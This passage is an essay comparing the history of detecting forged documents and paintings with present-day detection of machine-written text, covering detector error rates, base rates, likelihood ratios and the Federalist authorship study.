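# What the history of forgery detection predicts for telling machine-made text from human text

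## Forgery, machine-made text and the errors a detector can make

A forgery is an object, such as a painting, will, banknote or chronicle, that someone presents as having a false origin in order to deceive. Laws against forgery go back at least to about 80 BC, when, according to *History of Forgery* (2007), Rome prohibited the falsification of documents that passed land to heirs. The study of forgeries developed alongside forgery itself. In *Forgers and Critics*, the historian Anthony Grafton calls forgery the "criminal sibling" of scholarly criticism, and sometimes one person practised both. Annius of Viterbo, who in 1498 published histories he had forged under the names of ancient authors, also revived ancient rules for telling genuine sources from false ones.

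Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, teachers, admissions officers and editors have faced the related problem of telling whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of ordinary prose. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of writing to predict which words come next, and it can produce a competent essay on request. An AI-text detector is software that scores a finished text for signs that a language model wrote it. Its developers are in a position much like that of the old forgery examiners, because they must work out how something was made after the fact, and some of the people hiding the answer study the tests. People have been forging and detecting forgeries for far longer, so that history is a reasonable place to look for how detectors will fare as models and evasion tools change.

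### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Authenticating an object means checking whether it is what someone claims it is, so the answer depends on the claim as well as the object. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, in *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* (2011), a party offering an item in a United States federal court must support a finding that it "is what the proponent claims it is". In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (2007), the philosopher Sherri Irvin lists several ways a claim about a picture can be false. The forger may copy an existing work, paint a new one in a known artist's manner, as Han van Meegeren did with Vermeer in the 1930s, or invent an artist altogether. The forger may also falsify only the papers of an innocently made picture, in which case examining the paint will reveal nothing wrong.

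Authorship attribution uses writing style to infer which person wrote a text. It normally requires a list of candidates and some exemplars, which are samples of known origin to compare with the questioned document. The text need not involve deception. An anonymous pamphlet, for example, carries no false name.

An AI-text detector only tries to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) treats this as a simplified form of attribution with two possible sources. It distinguishes this task from the harder ones of identifying which model wrote a text and recognising texts that a human and a model wrote together.

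A university usually wants to know whether a student broke a rule. *Who Wrote This?* (Santiago Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, lists the steps from a detector's output to that conclusion: the text resembles machine writing, a machine probably produced it, this student used a machine, and this student did something forbidden. Each step needs further evidence, and Schnell holds that a detector can contribute to the first one or two at most. A student may write an essay and still have used banned help, or may use a permitted grammar checker without breaking any rule.

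### Object, style and provenance

Art experts divide their evidence into scientific analysis, connoisseurship and provenance research, according to *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues, 2025). Art Recognition, a company that sells AI analysis of paintings, developed the framework, and the nonprofit Center for Art Law co-wrote it. The conservation scientist James Martin compares the three kinds of evidence to the legs of a stool, according to the Kallir Research Institute's *Art Authentication is Not an Exact Science*.

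Scientific analysis examines an object's physical materials, such as paper, ink, canvas and pigment. It is valuable because it can refute a claim outright. A paint that did not exist at the supposed date rules out that date, however convincing the brushwork. Martin exposed the fakes sold by the Knoedler gallery in New York by proving that their makers had used anachronistic and atypical materials.

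Connoisseurship is the trained judgement of style. The equivalent for prose examines vocabulary, sentence structure and statistical patterns that software measures. Many early AI-text detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text; the more predictable the wording, the lower the perplexity. Stylistic evidence is nearly always a matter of degree, because people share habits of style and can change their own.

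Provenance is the record of where a document came from and who held it, as distinct from its content or style. Rule 901 lets a party authenticate an old document largely on this basis if it is at least 20 years old, was found where a genuine one would probably be, and does not look suspicious. The drafting committee extended the provision to electronically stored data and noted that custody becomes correspondingly more important as appearance becomes less so, a point that bears directly on machine-made text.

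When someone pastes an essay into a detector, the detector can analyze only its style. There is no physical object to test, and any record of drafting stays on the writer's computer.

### Counting a detector's errors

Most detectors calculate a score, and someone then chooses a threshold, the score above which the software flags a text as machine-made. Two rates describe the result:

- detection rate = flagged machine-made texts ÷ all machine-made texts
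- false-positive rate = flagged human-written texts ÷ all human-written texts

The detection rate is also called sensitivity, power, recall or the true-positive rate. It means little without the false-positive rate, and vice versa, since a program that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every human text. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but wrongly flags more human text, and raising it does the reverse. If some texts could have come from either source, no threshold can eliminate both kinds of error.

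Researchers therefore often fix one rate and report the other. *AEyeDE* (2026), which proposes a new detector, gives its detection rate at the threshold where 1% of human-written samples are wrongly flagged, on the ground that academic and forensic users cannot accept false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows how much the setting matters. The researchers ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays, and both had very low false-positive rates when only a verdict of "AI" counted. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence, its false-positive rate per essay rose tenfold on the same essays.

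Researchers can measure false positives on text that predates ChatGPT, because every flag on it is an error. The admissions study used essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages collected from 2019 to 2021. No equivalent material exists for measuring the detection rate. The admissions study could not estimate how many machine-written essays its detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Researchers usually generate machine text themselves instead, but the rate they measure describes only that text, which may be easier to catch than what a determined cheat hands in.

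### From a flag to a probability

Both rates give the chance that an item of known origin will be flagged. A teacher with a flagged essay instead needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged item really is machine-made (or, for a document examiner, forged). It depends on the base rate, the share of machine-made or forged items among all items examined.

Schnell works through an example with 10,000 essays and an imaginary detector that has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of the essays are machine-made, the detector flags 95 of those 100 essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about 16% of its 590 flags are correct. If half the essays are machine-made, it flags 4,750 machine-made essays and 250 human ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. The middle row below applies the same arithmetic to a base rate of 10%.

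| Base rate | Machine-made essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The calculation is easier to carry around in the form of odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that an essay is machine-made. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then reads:

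**odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is machine-made than if it is not. For a flag, it equals the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 95 ÷ 5 = 19. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is machine-made by this ratio. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, which is the 16% in the table. Even odds would rise to 19 to 1, or 95%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% while keeping the detection rate would raise the ratio to 95, but at a base rate of 1% a flag would still be wrong slightly more often than right.

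Forensic scientists use the same quantity. In *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer from the European network of forensic laboratories written for lawyers, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) explain that a ratio of 10,000 means the findings are 10,000 times more probable under one account of events than under an alternative. A ratio of 1 supports neither account, and a ratio below 1 supports the alternative. Champod and colleagues insist on at least two accounts because a finding that is "consistent with" guilt may be just as consistent with innocence.

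The ratio also changes with the question. In their worked burglary case, a bloodstain on a broken window frame matches the suspect's DNA, and the match is over a billion times more probable if he left the stain than if an unknown, unrelated person did. His DNA on the hammer's handle is only about 400 times more probable if he handled the hammer than if someone else did and his DNA reached it indirectly. The ratio can therefore be very different for a question about the source of a trace and a question about what somebody did with an object. The same applies to whether a model produced certain sentences and whether a student cheated.

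A ratio of 19 is also an average over the writers the testers happened to sample. If the false-positive rate among some group of students were 20%, the ratio for a flag on one of their essays would be under 5. Many detectors report a percentage instead of a plain flag, and readers may mistake it for the probability that a machine wrote the essay. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled score, a ranking against some reference collection or an estimate of the share of machine-like sentences. Readers can't interpret it as a probability of machine authorship without knowing what base rate the developers assumed.

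### Where the comparison with forgery holds

Examiners of suspected forgeries and of suspected machine-made text both have to infer how a finished product was made, usually without having seen it made. Both may also face an adaptive forger, someone who learns which tests will be applied and changes the product to pass them. With text, this may be a student who rewords a draft until it passes a detector, or who runs it through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites machine-made text so that detectors score it as human.

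A detection rate measured on unaltered text does not show how well a detector works once people alter machine-made text to evade it. Their changes can lower the detection rate while the false-positive rate stays at 5%, because honest writers do not change what they do. If the detection rate drops from 95% to 20%, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 19 to 4. Fewer than one flag in 25 is then correct if 1% of texts are machine-made. If the detection rate drops to 5%, a flag carries no information. As the detection rate falls, the detector still flags as many innocent people as before, and they make up a growing share of those it flags.

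### Where it fails

A digital text has no ink or paper to examine, so investigators lose the kind of evidence that has been most able to settle a case regardless of style. They are left with style, which an adaptive forger can change most freely, and provenance records, if anyone kept them.

A model also does not normally imitate one named author. An examiner of a supposed Vermeer can compare it with accepted Vermeers, but a detector has to compare an essay with human writing in general, and Schnell argues that no single, stable body of such writing exists. A child in an examination and a scientist working in a second language write differently for reasons unrelated to machines. Machine output also varies with the model, the version and the instructions. *Forgery and plagiarism* distinguishes the forger, who passes off his own work as another person's, from the plagiarist, who passes off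 another's work as his own. A student who submits a machine-written essay is closer to the plagiarist. This gives the examiner of essays one advantage over the examiner of paintings, because the suspect's name is on the page, and the suspect can be questioned and may have left earlier writing to compare.

Machine help also differs from forgery in that teachers often allow it and sometimes require it. In the *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) from HEPI, a British higher education think tank, 94% of undergraduates said they used generative AI to help with assessed work, and 12% said they included AI-generated text in it directly. In the breakdown in The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*, 61% used it to explain concepts and 25% generated text that they edited before submitting. These are shares of students, not essays, but they show that the base rate in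 the same population could be 94%, 25% or 12%, depending on what counts as machine-made.

Many texts have no single origin. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are to change text the user supplied. Conventional detectors label a text "human" or "AI", but *MixDetect* (2026) argues that for edited text the useful measurement is how much of it a machine changed. Schnell's own essay fits neither label, because a model generated portions of the early drafts, while Schnell chose the problem, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most sections, sometimes using a model to polish the language afterwards.

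Machine text costs almost nothing to produce. The Kallir Research Institute notes that very few forgers have the talent to create an original work in a famous artist's style that would fool even moderately informed people, and that scarcity has always limited the supply of good fakes. Language models remove this limit, so the base rate of machine-made text can climb within a school year. Someone with access to a detector can also generate twenty versions of an essay, score them all and submit the one that passes.

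## Case histories: forgers who learned what examiners looked for

Forgers adapted to tests long before detection software existed. Grafton argues in *Forgers and Critics* that forgery and scholarly criticism developed together. Scholars improved their methods because forgers had deceived them, and forgers improved their work by studying the scholars. In *The House of Forgery*, Dunne describes the two, on this view, as "mutually reinforcing". The Renaissance scholar Erasmus exposed a supposed correspondence between Seneca and St Paul as a forgery, and also forged a treatise that he attributed to St Cyprian.

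Grafton also argues that forgeries fail because the language and assumptions of the forger's own period get into the work, even as he tries to imagine how the text looked when it was new and how it should look after centuries of wear. In a passage that m.f.c. quotes in *a critical perspective*, Grafton compares the forger's work to a flight simulator, which shows the pilot a detailed picture straight ahead and only a vague one at the edges. If that is right, a forger should pass the tests he knows about and fail on something he did not think to imitate. Five well-known cases provide a rough check of this prediction.

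### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a decree in which the fourth-century Roman emperor supposedly gave a large part of his empire to the pope. An unknown forger wrote it, probably in the eighth century. Nobody authenticated it in the modern sense. Medieval popes cited it, church lawyers copied it into their collections, and many opponents argued only that Constantine had no right to make the gift.

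The decree had to seem plausible to readers whose Latin was much like the forger's. Hardly anyone then studied how Latin had changed since antiquity, so the forger had little reason to disguise his usage.

In 1440, the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine, a forgery that had lasted about 700 years. He examined its Latin closely and showed that nobody could have written it in Constantine's time. The Biblical Archaeology Society calls this the most famous moment in the rise of Renaissance historical criticism. Valla objected, for instance, that the document mentions "satraps" at Rome and names Constantinople as a seat of the church before the city existed. He was working for a king in conflict with the pope, but any good Latinist could check his arguments.

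### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

In 1937 a lawyer brought Abraham Bredius, a renowned authority on Vermeer, *The Supper at Emmaus*, which the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren had just finished. Bredius declared it genuine and, according to FutureLearn's *Famous art forgery*, one of Vermeer's finest works.

Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren* describes a simple test that examiners of the time used to judge a painting's age. They swabbed the surface with alcohol and tried to push a heated needle into the paint. Recent oil paint leaves colour on the swab and gives way to the needle. Oil paint takes about fifty years to harden fully, so a picture that resisted both was presumably old.

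Van Meegeren knew this and spent four years on the problem, according to Essential Vermeer. He mixed his pigments with Bakelite, an early plastic, instead of oil, and baked the canvas until the paint was hard. For the canvas, he used a real seventeenth-century painting, removing most of the picture with pumice and water but preserving the network of cracks. He also prepared for the connoisseurs, basing the composition on Caravaggio's treatment of the same subject to fit what art historians then believed about Vermeer. Scholars concluded that Vermeer had studied Caravaggio's work, according to Simon Dickinson's *Han van Meegeren and the fake Vermeers*.

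In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested Han van Meegeren for selling a Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it. No examiner had caught him, and his earlier fake Vermeer, *Emmaus*, had passed as genuine for eight years.

The scientific evidence came afterwards, when Paul Coremans, director of the Belgian museums' laboratory, examined a dozen paintings and materials from the studio. The University of Bristol's *The Hans Van Meegeren Forgeries* reports that all the paints contained traces of the plastic resin and that two of the paintings contained cobalt blue, a pigment nobody made before the nineteenth century. X-rays showed remains of older pictures underneath. According to RKD's *Counting Vermeer*, they also showed far fewer cracks than were visible on the surface, whereas in a genuine old master the two crack patterns match.

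Winterthur calls the swab and needle the only forensic test of a painting's age in that period, which seems too strong, since X-ray photography was already decades old in 1937. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* reports that a later analysis of *Emmaus* found pigments that came into use long after Vermeer's death, though researchers had long believed that van Meegeren used only seventeenth-century ones. Examiners could probably have caught him sooner with tests they already had.

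### The Hitler diaries

On 22 April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Hitler's diaries. It had paid 9.3 million marks for 62 volumes, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Stern Presents Hitler's Diaries (April 1983)*. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged and supplied them through a *Stern* reporter, Gerd Heidemann.

According to a popular account by the physician Lyle, *Stern*'s publisher agreed to buy the Hitler diaries in February 1981 without consulting a historian or document examiner. It later sent photocopied samples to Max Frei-Sulzer, formerly of the Zurich police, and the American examiner Ordway Hilton, without telling them that the papers belonged to a diary. Both accepted the handwriting as Hitler's. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper also endorsed the diaries, but then expressed doubts at *Stern*'s press conference.

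Kujau seems to have prepared mainly for readers who would check the contents. According to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*, Hans Booms, president of the German Federal Archives, said Kujau had taken much of the text from a 1962 edition of Hitler's speeches and proclamations. Entries copied from such a book would agree with the public record. Kujau took much less trouble over materials. Lyle lists a paper whitener that manufacturers did not use until 1954, modern binding threads and ink less than a year old.

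Government laboratories soon settled the matter once they had the actual volumes. The Press' *Diaries 'forgeries'* (1983) reported the West German government's announcement on 6 May that the materials dated from after the war. By then the publisher had had the diaries for more than two years, and they had been public for two weeks.

Some experts had needed less evidence. The New York autograph dealer Charles Hamilton judged from photocopies that the writing was too smooth to be Hitler's, Time reported. David Crown, who had run the CIA's laboratory for questioned documents, took about 30 seconds to reach the same conclusion, according to *The Pursuit of Fakery*. Such stories are hard to weigh because experts who guessed wrong at a glance have less reason to tell theirs.

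### Mark Hofmann's American documents

Mark Hofmann, a dealer in Salt Lake City, forged documents from American history, most famously from the early years of the Mormon church. His first major success, in 1980, was the Anthon transcript, a sheet of characters that the church's founder, Joseph Smith, had supposedly copied from golden plates. The historian Leonard Arrington noted in a diary that Dean Jessee, the church's handwriting specialist, was convinced the handwriting was Smith's and judged the paper and ink to be from the right period.

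FBI experts also found no evidence of forgery in the "salamander letter", supposedly written in 1830 by Smith's early follower Martin Harris, which gave a magical account of how Smith found the plates. In 1985 Hofmann offered a supposed copy of the *Oath of a Freeman*, a lost sheet from about 1639 that would have been the oldest surviving print from English North America. The Library of Congress reported that its studies "revealed no evidence that would contravene a mid-17th century date" (Wilonsky, 2021, *Notorious Forgery*). James Gilreath, a historian at the Library, later pointed out that this finding fell well short of authentication. The Library declined the sheet over its price, provenance and title, and the American Antiquarian Society then offered $250,000 for it.

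Hofmann had thought about such tests since his teens. In his confession, quoted in Tanner and Tanner's *Hofmann Talks!*, he described adding a mint mark to a coin, which the US Treasury then pronounced genuine. He said that was when he "lost respect for forensic examination". In a 1982 magazine interview, reprinted in Sunstone's *Before the Bombs*, he explained how a laboratory could measure the oxidation of ink to find out how long it had been on the paper. At the time, he was selling documents whose ink he had oxidised himself. He wrote them on blank leaves from old books in iron-gall ink, the most common ink of the period, which he mixed himself and aged with chemicals such as hydrogen peroxide and ammonia.

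Hofmann took similar care over the letter's wording. In Howe's *Mormonism Unvailed*, a hostile book of 1834, a toad "transformed itself into a spirit" and struck Smith. Hofmann changed the toad to a salamander, which he thought suited folk magic better, and changed "transformed" to "transfigured" to avoid seeming to copy. Jerald Tanner, a critic of the church, still noticed the resemblance and raised the possibility of forgery in print in March 1984, even though the letter supported his own view of Smith. Others replied that the parallels could equally be evidence of authenticity.

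By October 1985 Hofmann was deep in debt and had promised a collection of papers that did not exist. He killed two people with pipe bombs, and later confessed that he did it to keep his forgeries from being discovered (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Investigators in the murder case brought in two document examiners, William Flynn and George Throckmorton. Sillitoe's *The Mormon Documents' Day in Court* describes their evidence in detail.

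Under the microscope, the examiners saw fine cracks in the ink of one questioned document after another. They then found the same cracks in only a few lines on the back of a promissory note from the supposedly genuine material, and that note turned out to have come from Hofmann too. Flynn eventually examined 461 nineteenth-century documents. Every document with cracked ink had come from Hofmann, although some of his documents had no cracks.

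This was a correlation, and the defence pointed out that nobody had used cracked ink as a sign of forgery before, so Flynn tried to reproduce the cracking. He cut quills from turkey feathers, made iron-gall ink from old recipes and aged it with sodium hydroxide. The chemical darkened plain ink at once but did not crack it. When he added sugar or gum arabic, as nineteenth-century writers had done to give ink body, the same treatment cracked it. Throckmorton washed, bleached and deacidified old documents to see whether conservation work could explain the cracks, but none of these treatments caused any.

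The experiments made cracked ink a much more convincing sign of forgery than the correlation alone had, but some forgeries lacked it. The Anthon transcript had no cracks because Hofmann had not added gum or sugar to the ink, so the examiners relied on acid burns and brown marks from uneven heating. According to FAIR, Throckmorton has since cautioned that detecting forgeries often takes more than a simple test like checking for cracked ink.

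The evidence came out in court in the spring of 1986, five and a half years after the church acquired the Anthon transcript. Hofmann pleaded guilty the following January.

### The Vinland Map

The Vinland Map purports to be a fifteenth-century world map and shows part of the North American coast as an island called Vinland. The British Museum suspected a forgery and refused to buy it in 1957, according to Gizmodo Australia. NHPR's *The Vinland Map, Thought To Be The Oldest Map Of America* (2021) recounts that Yale acquired the map, let a small group of scholars study it in secret, and unveiled it in 1965 with a book about their findings.

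The map did pass some tests. Its wormholes didn't match those in the medieval text bound with it, which looked suspicious until a second medieval volume turned up with holes that matched both. Radiocarbon dating later put the parchment in the fifteenth century. The forger is unknown, but he evidently understood that he needed old parchment. Smithsonian Magazine reports that someone also altered a Latin note on the back to make the map seem more authentic.

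In the early 1970s, a Yale-funded analysis by the chemist Walter McCrone found that the ink on the Vinland Map contained anatase, a form of titanium dioxide first used commercially in the 1920s, according to The Analytical Scientist's *Analytical Mythbusting*. The Yale curator Raymond Clemens considers that analysis sufficient proof of forgery, but some people kept defending the map, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale releases new study proving — again — that the so-called oldest map*. They had some support from a team at the University of California, Davis, which measured only traces of titanium in the 1980s.

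Yale began its own study in 2017. Its researchers scanned the whole map with X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements without removing a sample, and announced in 2021 that they had found titanium throughout the ink. The work took at least 100 hours on instruments Yale already had. The first strong evidence had come nine years after the unveiling, but it took almost five more decades to be generally accepted.

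| Case | Who accepted it | What it passed | What the forger prepared for | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation of Constantine | Medieval popes and church lawyers | Readers' sense of what was plausible | Nothing beyond that, as far as anyone knows | Valla's study of its Latin | About 700 years |
| *The Supper at Emmaus* | Bredius | Judgement of style; the paint was also made to resist the solvent and needle | Both of these | Confession, then chemistry and X-rays | 8 years |
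| Hitler diaries | Frei-Sulzer, Hilton, Trevor-Roper | Handwriting comparison, agreement with known events | Checks on content and handwriting | Post-war materials | 2 years with the publisher, 2 weeks in public |
| Hofmann's documents | Mormon church specialists, FBI experts | Handwriting, paper and ink examination | Most laboratory tests then in use | Cracked ink, after a murder inquiry | 5½ years |
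| Vinland Map | Yale's chosen scholars | Wormholes, age of the parchment | Age of the parchment | Titanium in the ink | 9 years to the first finding, 56 to Yale's own |

### What the forgers missed

Grafton's account fits Hofmann best. *The Forgery Murders* (American Association of Chemistry Teachers, 2021) reports that investigators found Charles Hamilton's manual for detecting forgeries, *Great Forgers and Famous Fakes*, among Hofmann's belongings, and that it contained a recipe for iron-gall ink. Flynn used the same book to reproduce the ink when he investigated the forgeries. Throckmorton told the court that the book also describes one of the methods behind the forged letters, cutting an old folded letter in half and writing new text on the half with the genuine postmark. Hamilton, who had recognized the Hitler diaries as fakes from photocopies, said of Hofmann, "He fooled me—he fooled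 everybody."

Van Meegeren fits about half of the thesis. He adapted to the critics with great success, but they did not respond until he told them what he had done. The Hitler diaries hardly fit at all. Kujau's materials would have failed a routine laboratory examination at any time, and he succeeded as far as he did because *Stern* wanted secrecy and limited what its experts saw. The Donation supports only the narrower claim that forgeries taught scholars to read more critically, because its author had no critics like Valla to learn from.

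In four of the five cases, the decisive evidence was something the forger had overlooked or could not have foreseen. Exposing the Vinland Map also required laboratory methods that were probably unavailable when its forger worked. Broken provenance alone did not settle any of the cases, but it mattered in Hofmann's, where Flynn and Throckmorton could conclude little from the cracks until they asked where each document had come from.

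Examiners gained an advantage over time, because a forger cannot revise an object after selling it. Yale could re-examine the same ink half a century later with a better instrument. A finished essay is also fixed, and someone could run a better detector on it in ten years, but a university has to decide about it within weeks.

Most of the decisive evidence in these cases was also physical. Only Valla's case was settled by wording alone, so it is the closest precedent for a detector that uses only text. He could argue from anachronism because the Donation was supposedly written a thousand years before his time. A student's essay is supposed to have been written this term, and a language model writes in current English, so there are usually no anachronisms to find.

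### Forged exemplars

Frei-Sulzer misjudged the Hitler diaries because he was at times comparing Kujau's handwriting with more of Kujau's handwriting, as HuffPost recounts. *Stern* gave him some authentic Hitler writing for comparison, but Heidemann added samples from a private collection, and Kujau had forged those too.

An examiner who unknowingly uses a forged exemplar can mistake evidence of forgery for evidence of authenticity. If the exemplar is by Hitler, a close match with a questioned page is more probable when Hitler wrote the page than when the forger, Kujau, did, so the likelihood ratio favours Hitler. If the exemplar is by Kujau, a close match is more probable when Kujau wrote the page, but the examiner still counts it as evidence for Hitler. More skill does not help, since a better examiner will see the match more clearly. Experts who compared the diaries with authenticated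 samples concluded that the handwriting did not match, according to EBSCO's *Hitler Diaries hoax*.

There is no sign that Kujau planned this, but Hofmann did it deliberately. The salamander letter was the only known long sample of Martin Harris's handwriting, so there was little to compare it with. In September 1985 Hofmann bought a prayer book that had belonged to the Harris family, and a few weeks later he traded it to the church. By then it had a verse at the back in the same hand as the letter. Flynn confirmed that the two matched. But a previous owner, Frances Magee, testified that the verse was not in the book when she had it, and Throckmorton found that the page seemed to have been inserted.

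*The Truth Is the Most Important Thing* describes using one forgery to support another as a hallmark of Hofmann's. He forged an 1865 letter to support a blessing he had forged earlier. To support another forgery, which mentioned a salamander, he told a reporter about a nonexistent church history that supposedly mentioned one too. In the transcript of his confession that Tanner and Tanner published, he called this "one forged idea to validate another forged idea".

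AI-text detectors depend on exemplars too, the human and machine writing that developers use to build and test them. Samples from before ChatGPT are fairly safe to treat as human. Someone has to know who wrote later samples, or machine text may be labelled as human. A teacher who compares a suspect essay with the student's earlier homework could make the same mistake if a model wrote the homework.

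### The forgeries nobody has found

These cases don't show how often examiners fail, because people learn of a forgery only when someone exposes it. Fifty known forgeries might be fifty out of sixty or fifty out of five thousand. Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of forgeries, which nobody knows.

The known cases are probably also unusual. Suppose each forgery independently has a 2% chance of exposure, and exposing one exposes its maker. Someone who sells one forgery has a 2% chance of being caught, and someone who sells fifty has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The numbers are invented, but the effect is general, so histories of forgery will include too many prolific forgers and too few who stopped early. They will also over-represent valuable objects, which attract more examination. Ensign's *Recent Events Involving Church History and Forged Documents* (1987) reports that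 the Mormon leader Dallin Oaks visited the Huntington Library in California in the 1980s and learned that it had no formal procedure for authenticating the many documents it acquired each year. Forgeries in such collections could remain there indefinitely.

Even after a forger confesses, the number of forgeries can remain unknown. In August 1987, after prosecutors had released the transcript of Hofmann's interviews, Oaks said the church was still unsure which of the documents it had acquired from him were genuine.

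Larger surveys help only a little. Grafton cites estimates that perhaps half of the legal documents from Merovingian France (roughly the fifth to eighth centuries) are fakes, as are two-thirds of the documents issued to churchmen before 1100. These estimates suggest that the base rate of forgery was once very high, but they depend on scholars' methods for recognising fakes, and the error rates of those methods are unknown.

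Stories about exposed forgeries also leave out genuine documents that experts wrongly condemned. Jean Mabillon, a French monk who drew up rules for judging old charters in the seventeenth century, feared that overcritical scholars would undermine monasteries by making this mistake. Monasteries relied on such charters to prove their rights to land and privileges, and were routinely accused of forgery.

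## Disputed attributions: identifying authors by writing style

Lorenzo Valla could expose the Donation of Constantine as a forgery because its Latin was from the wrong century. This method doesn't work when all the candidate authors lived at the same time and wrote about the same subjects. Scholars then have to look for habits that differ from person to person, and since the nineteenth century some have done so by counting. The logician Augustus de Morgan suggested average word length as a test of authorship. Patrick Juola explains in *Rowling and "Galbraith"* that this test works badly because most people are close to average and the same person uses longer words in a scientific article than in a letter to a cousin. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, has had better results with other measures, but only under certain conditions.

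### The disputed Federalist papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians agree on who wrote most of them, but the lists of authors attributed to Hamilton conflict with those attributed to Madison over twelve. Neither man hurried to claim his essays, probably because they sometimes contradicted positions he took later, and Hamilton died before his lists appeared.

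In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers by counting words. They published the full study as a book in 1964. The two men's styles were hard to tell apart. In the undisputed papers, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's averaged 34.59.

Mosteller and Wallace began by looking for words whose frequency depended on the writer rather than the subject. *War* was unsuitable because Hamilton never used it in 23 of the 48 papers they examined, but used it more than 14 times per thousand words in another. They preferred function words, such as *by*, *to* and *an*, which people need whatever they are writing about. They collected 165 candidate words and cut them to 30. The best was *upon*, which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison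 about once in six thousand.

They then estimated each man's rate for each word from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. In their simplified example, Hamilton uses *also* 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, so in a 2,000-word paper Hamilton would use it 0.5 times on average and Madison once. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, the probability of finding it four times is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10 in favour of Madison.

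In general, if *h* and *m* are Hamilton's and Madison's rates per thousand words, *w* is the paper's length in thousands of words and *x* is the number of times the word appears, then:

**likelihood ratio for Madison = (m ÷ h)ˣ × e^(w(h − m))**

The table applies this to the three words in their example.

| Word | Average if Hamilton wrote it | Average if Madison wrote it | Times found | Ratio for Madison |
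|---|---|---|---|---|
| *also* | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 9.7 |
| *an* | 12 | 9 | 7 | 2.7 |
| *because* | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| All three | | | | 24 |

If the words vary independently, their ratios multiply, so thirty words that are each weak evidence can together be very strong evidence. *Because* hardly helps, since the two men use it at nearly the same rate. But Hamilton would use *upon* about six times in 2,000 words, so by the same formula its absence in a text of that length favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1.

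The real calculation needed two corrections. First, writers use a word more in some essays than in others, which the Poisson formula does not account for, so Mosteller and Wallace also used the negative binomial distribution, which does. In one of Madison's known papers, an unusual number of *according*s gave odds of about 14,000 to 1 under the Poisson formula and 12 to 1 under the negative binomial. Second, they had picked words because the two men's rates looked different, and some of that difference was bound to be luck, so they moved the estimated rates closer together. For *also*, the observed rates of 0.28 and 0.70 became 0.31 and 0.67.

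Mosteller and Wallace also tried a simpler scoring method, and the results show how much such luck can matter. They chose and weighted 20 words using about half the papers of known authorship, then scored the other half. The method still separated the two authors completely, but the distance between their average scores fell from 6.9 standard deviations in the first half to 4.5 in the second. Words they had suspected of depending on subject matter lost most of their usefulness for telling the authors apart. Testing the method only on the papers used to build it would have made it look much better than it was.

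In the main study, the preferred model assigned all 98 papers of known authorship to the right author and all twelve disputed papers to Madison. After reducing the odds to allow for known approximations, Mosteller and Wallace put them at 80 to 1 for Madison in the weakest case, No. 55, and 800 to 1 in the next weakest, No. 56. Some of the unreduced odds were billions to one. Mosteller and Wallace did not take such figures at face value, because the model did not account for a blunder in the calculations or for Madison heavily rewriting Hamilton's drafts. The historian Douglass Adair had already credited Madison with all twelve papers, based on historical research.

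Later editing may also distort the evidence. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* questions the choice of comparison texts and stresses that editors made nearly a thousand small changes to the essays. Mosteller and Wallace had found that Hamilton himself added one of the two *whilst*s in No. 51 when he prepared a book edition. The word counted as evidence for Madison, but removing that instance barely changed the odds because so many other words also pointed to him.

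The problem suited the method unusually well. There were only two serious candidates, so evidence against Hamilton was evidence for Madison. Researchers could draw on over 200,000 words of known writing, much of it on similar subjects and from the same years. Neither man had any reason to disguise how often he wrote *by* or *upon*, and probably neither knew. The disputed papers were also fairly long. By chance, Hamilton would leave *upon* out of about one in 400 papers of 2,000 words, but out of more than one in five papers of 500 words, the length of many student essays.

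Papers with mixed authorship were harder to attribute. Hamilton and Madison both contributed to Federalist No. 20, and Madison's notes suggest that he borrowed much of it from Sir William Temple. Mosteller and Wallace could not tell whether Hamilton's words or Temple's had weakened the stylistic evidence for Madison.

### Authors missing from the list

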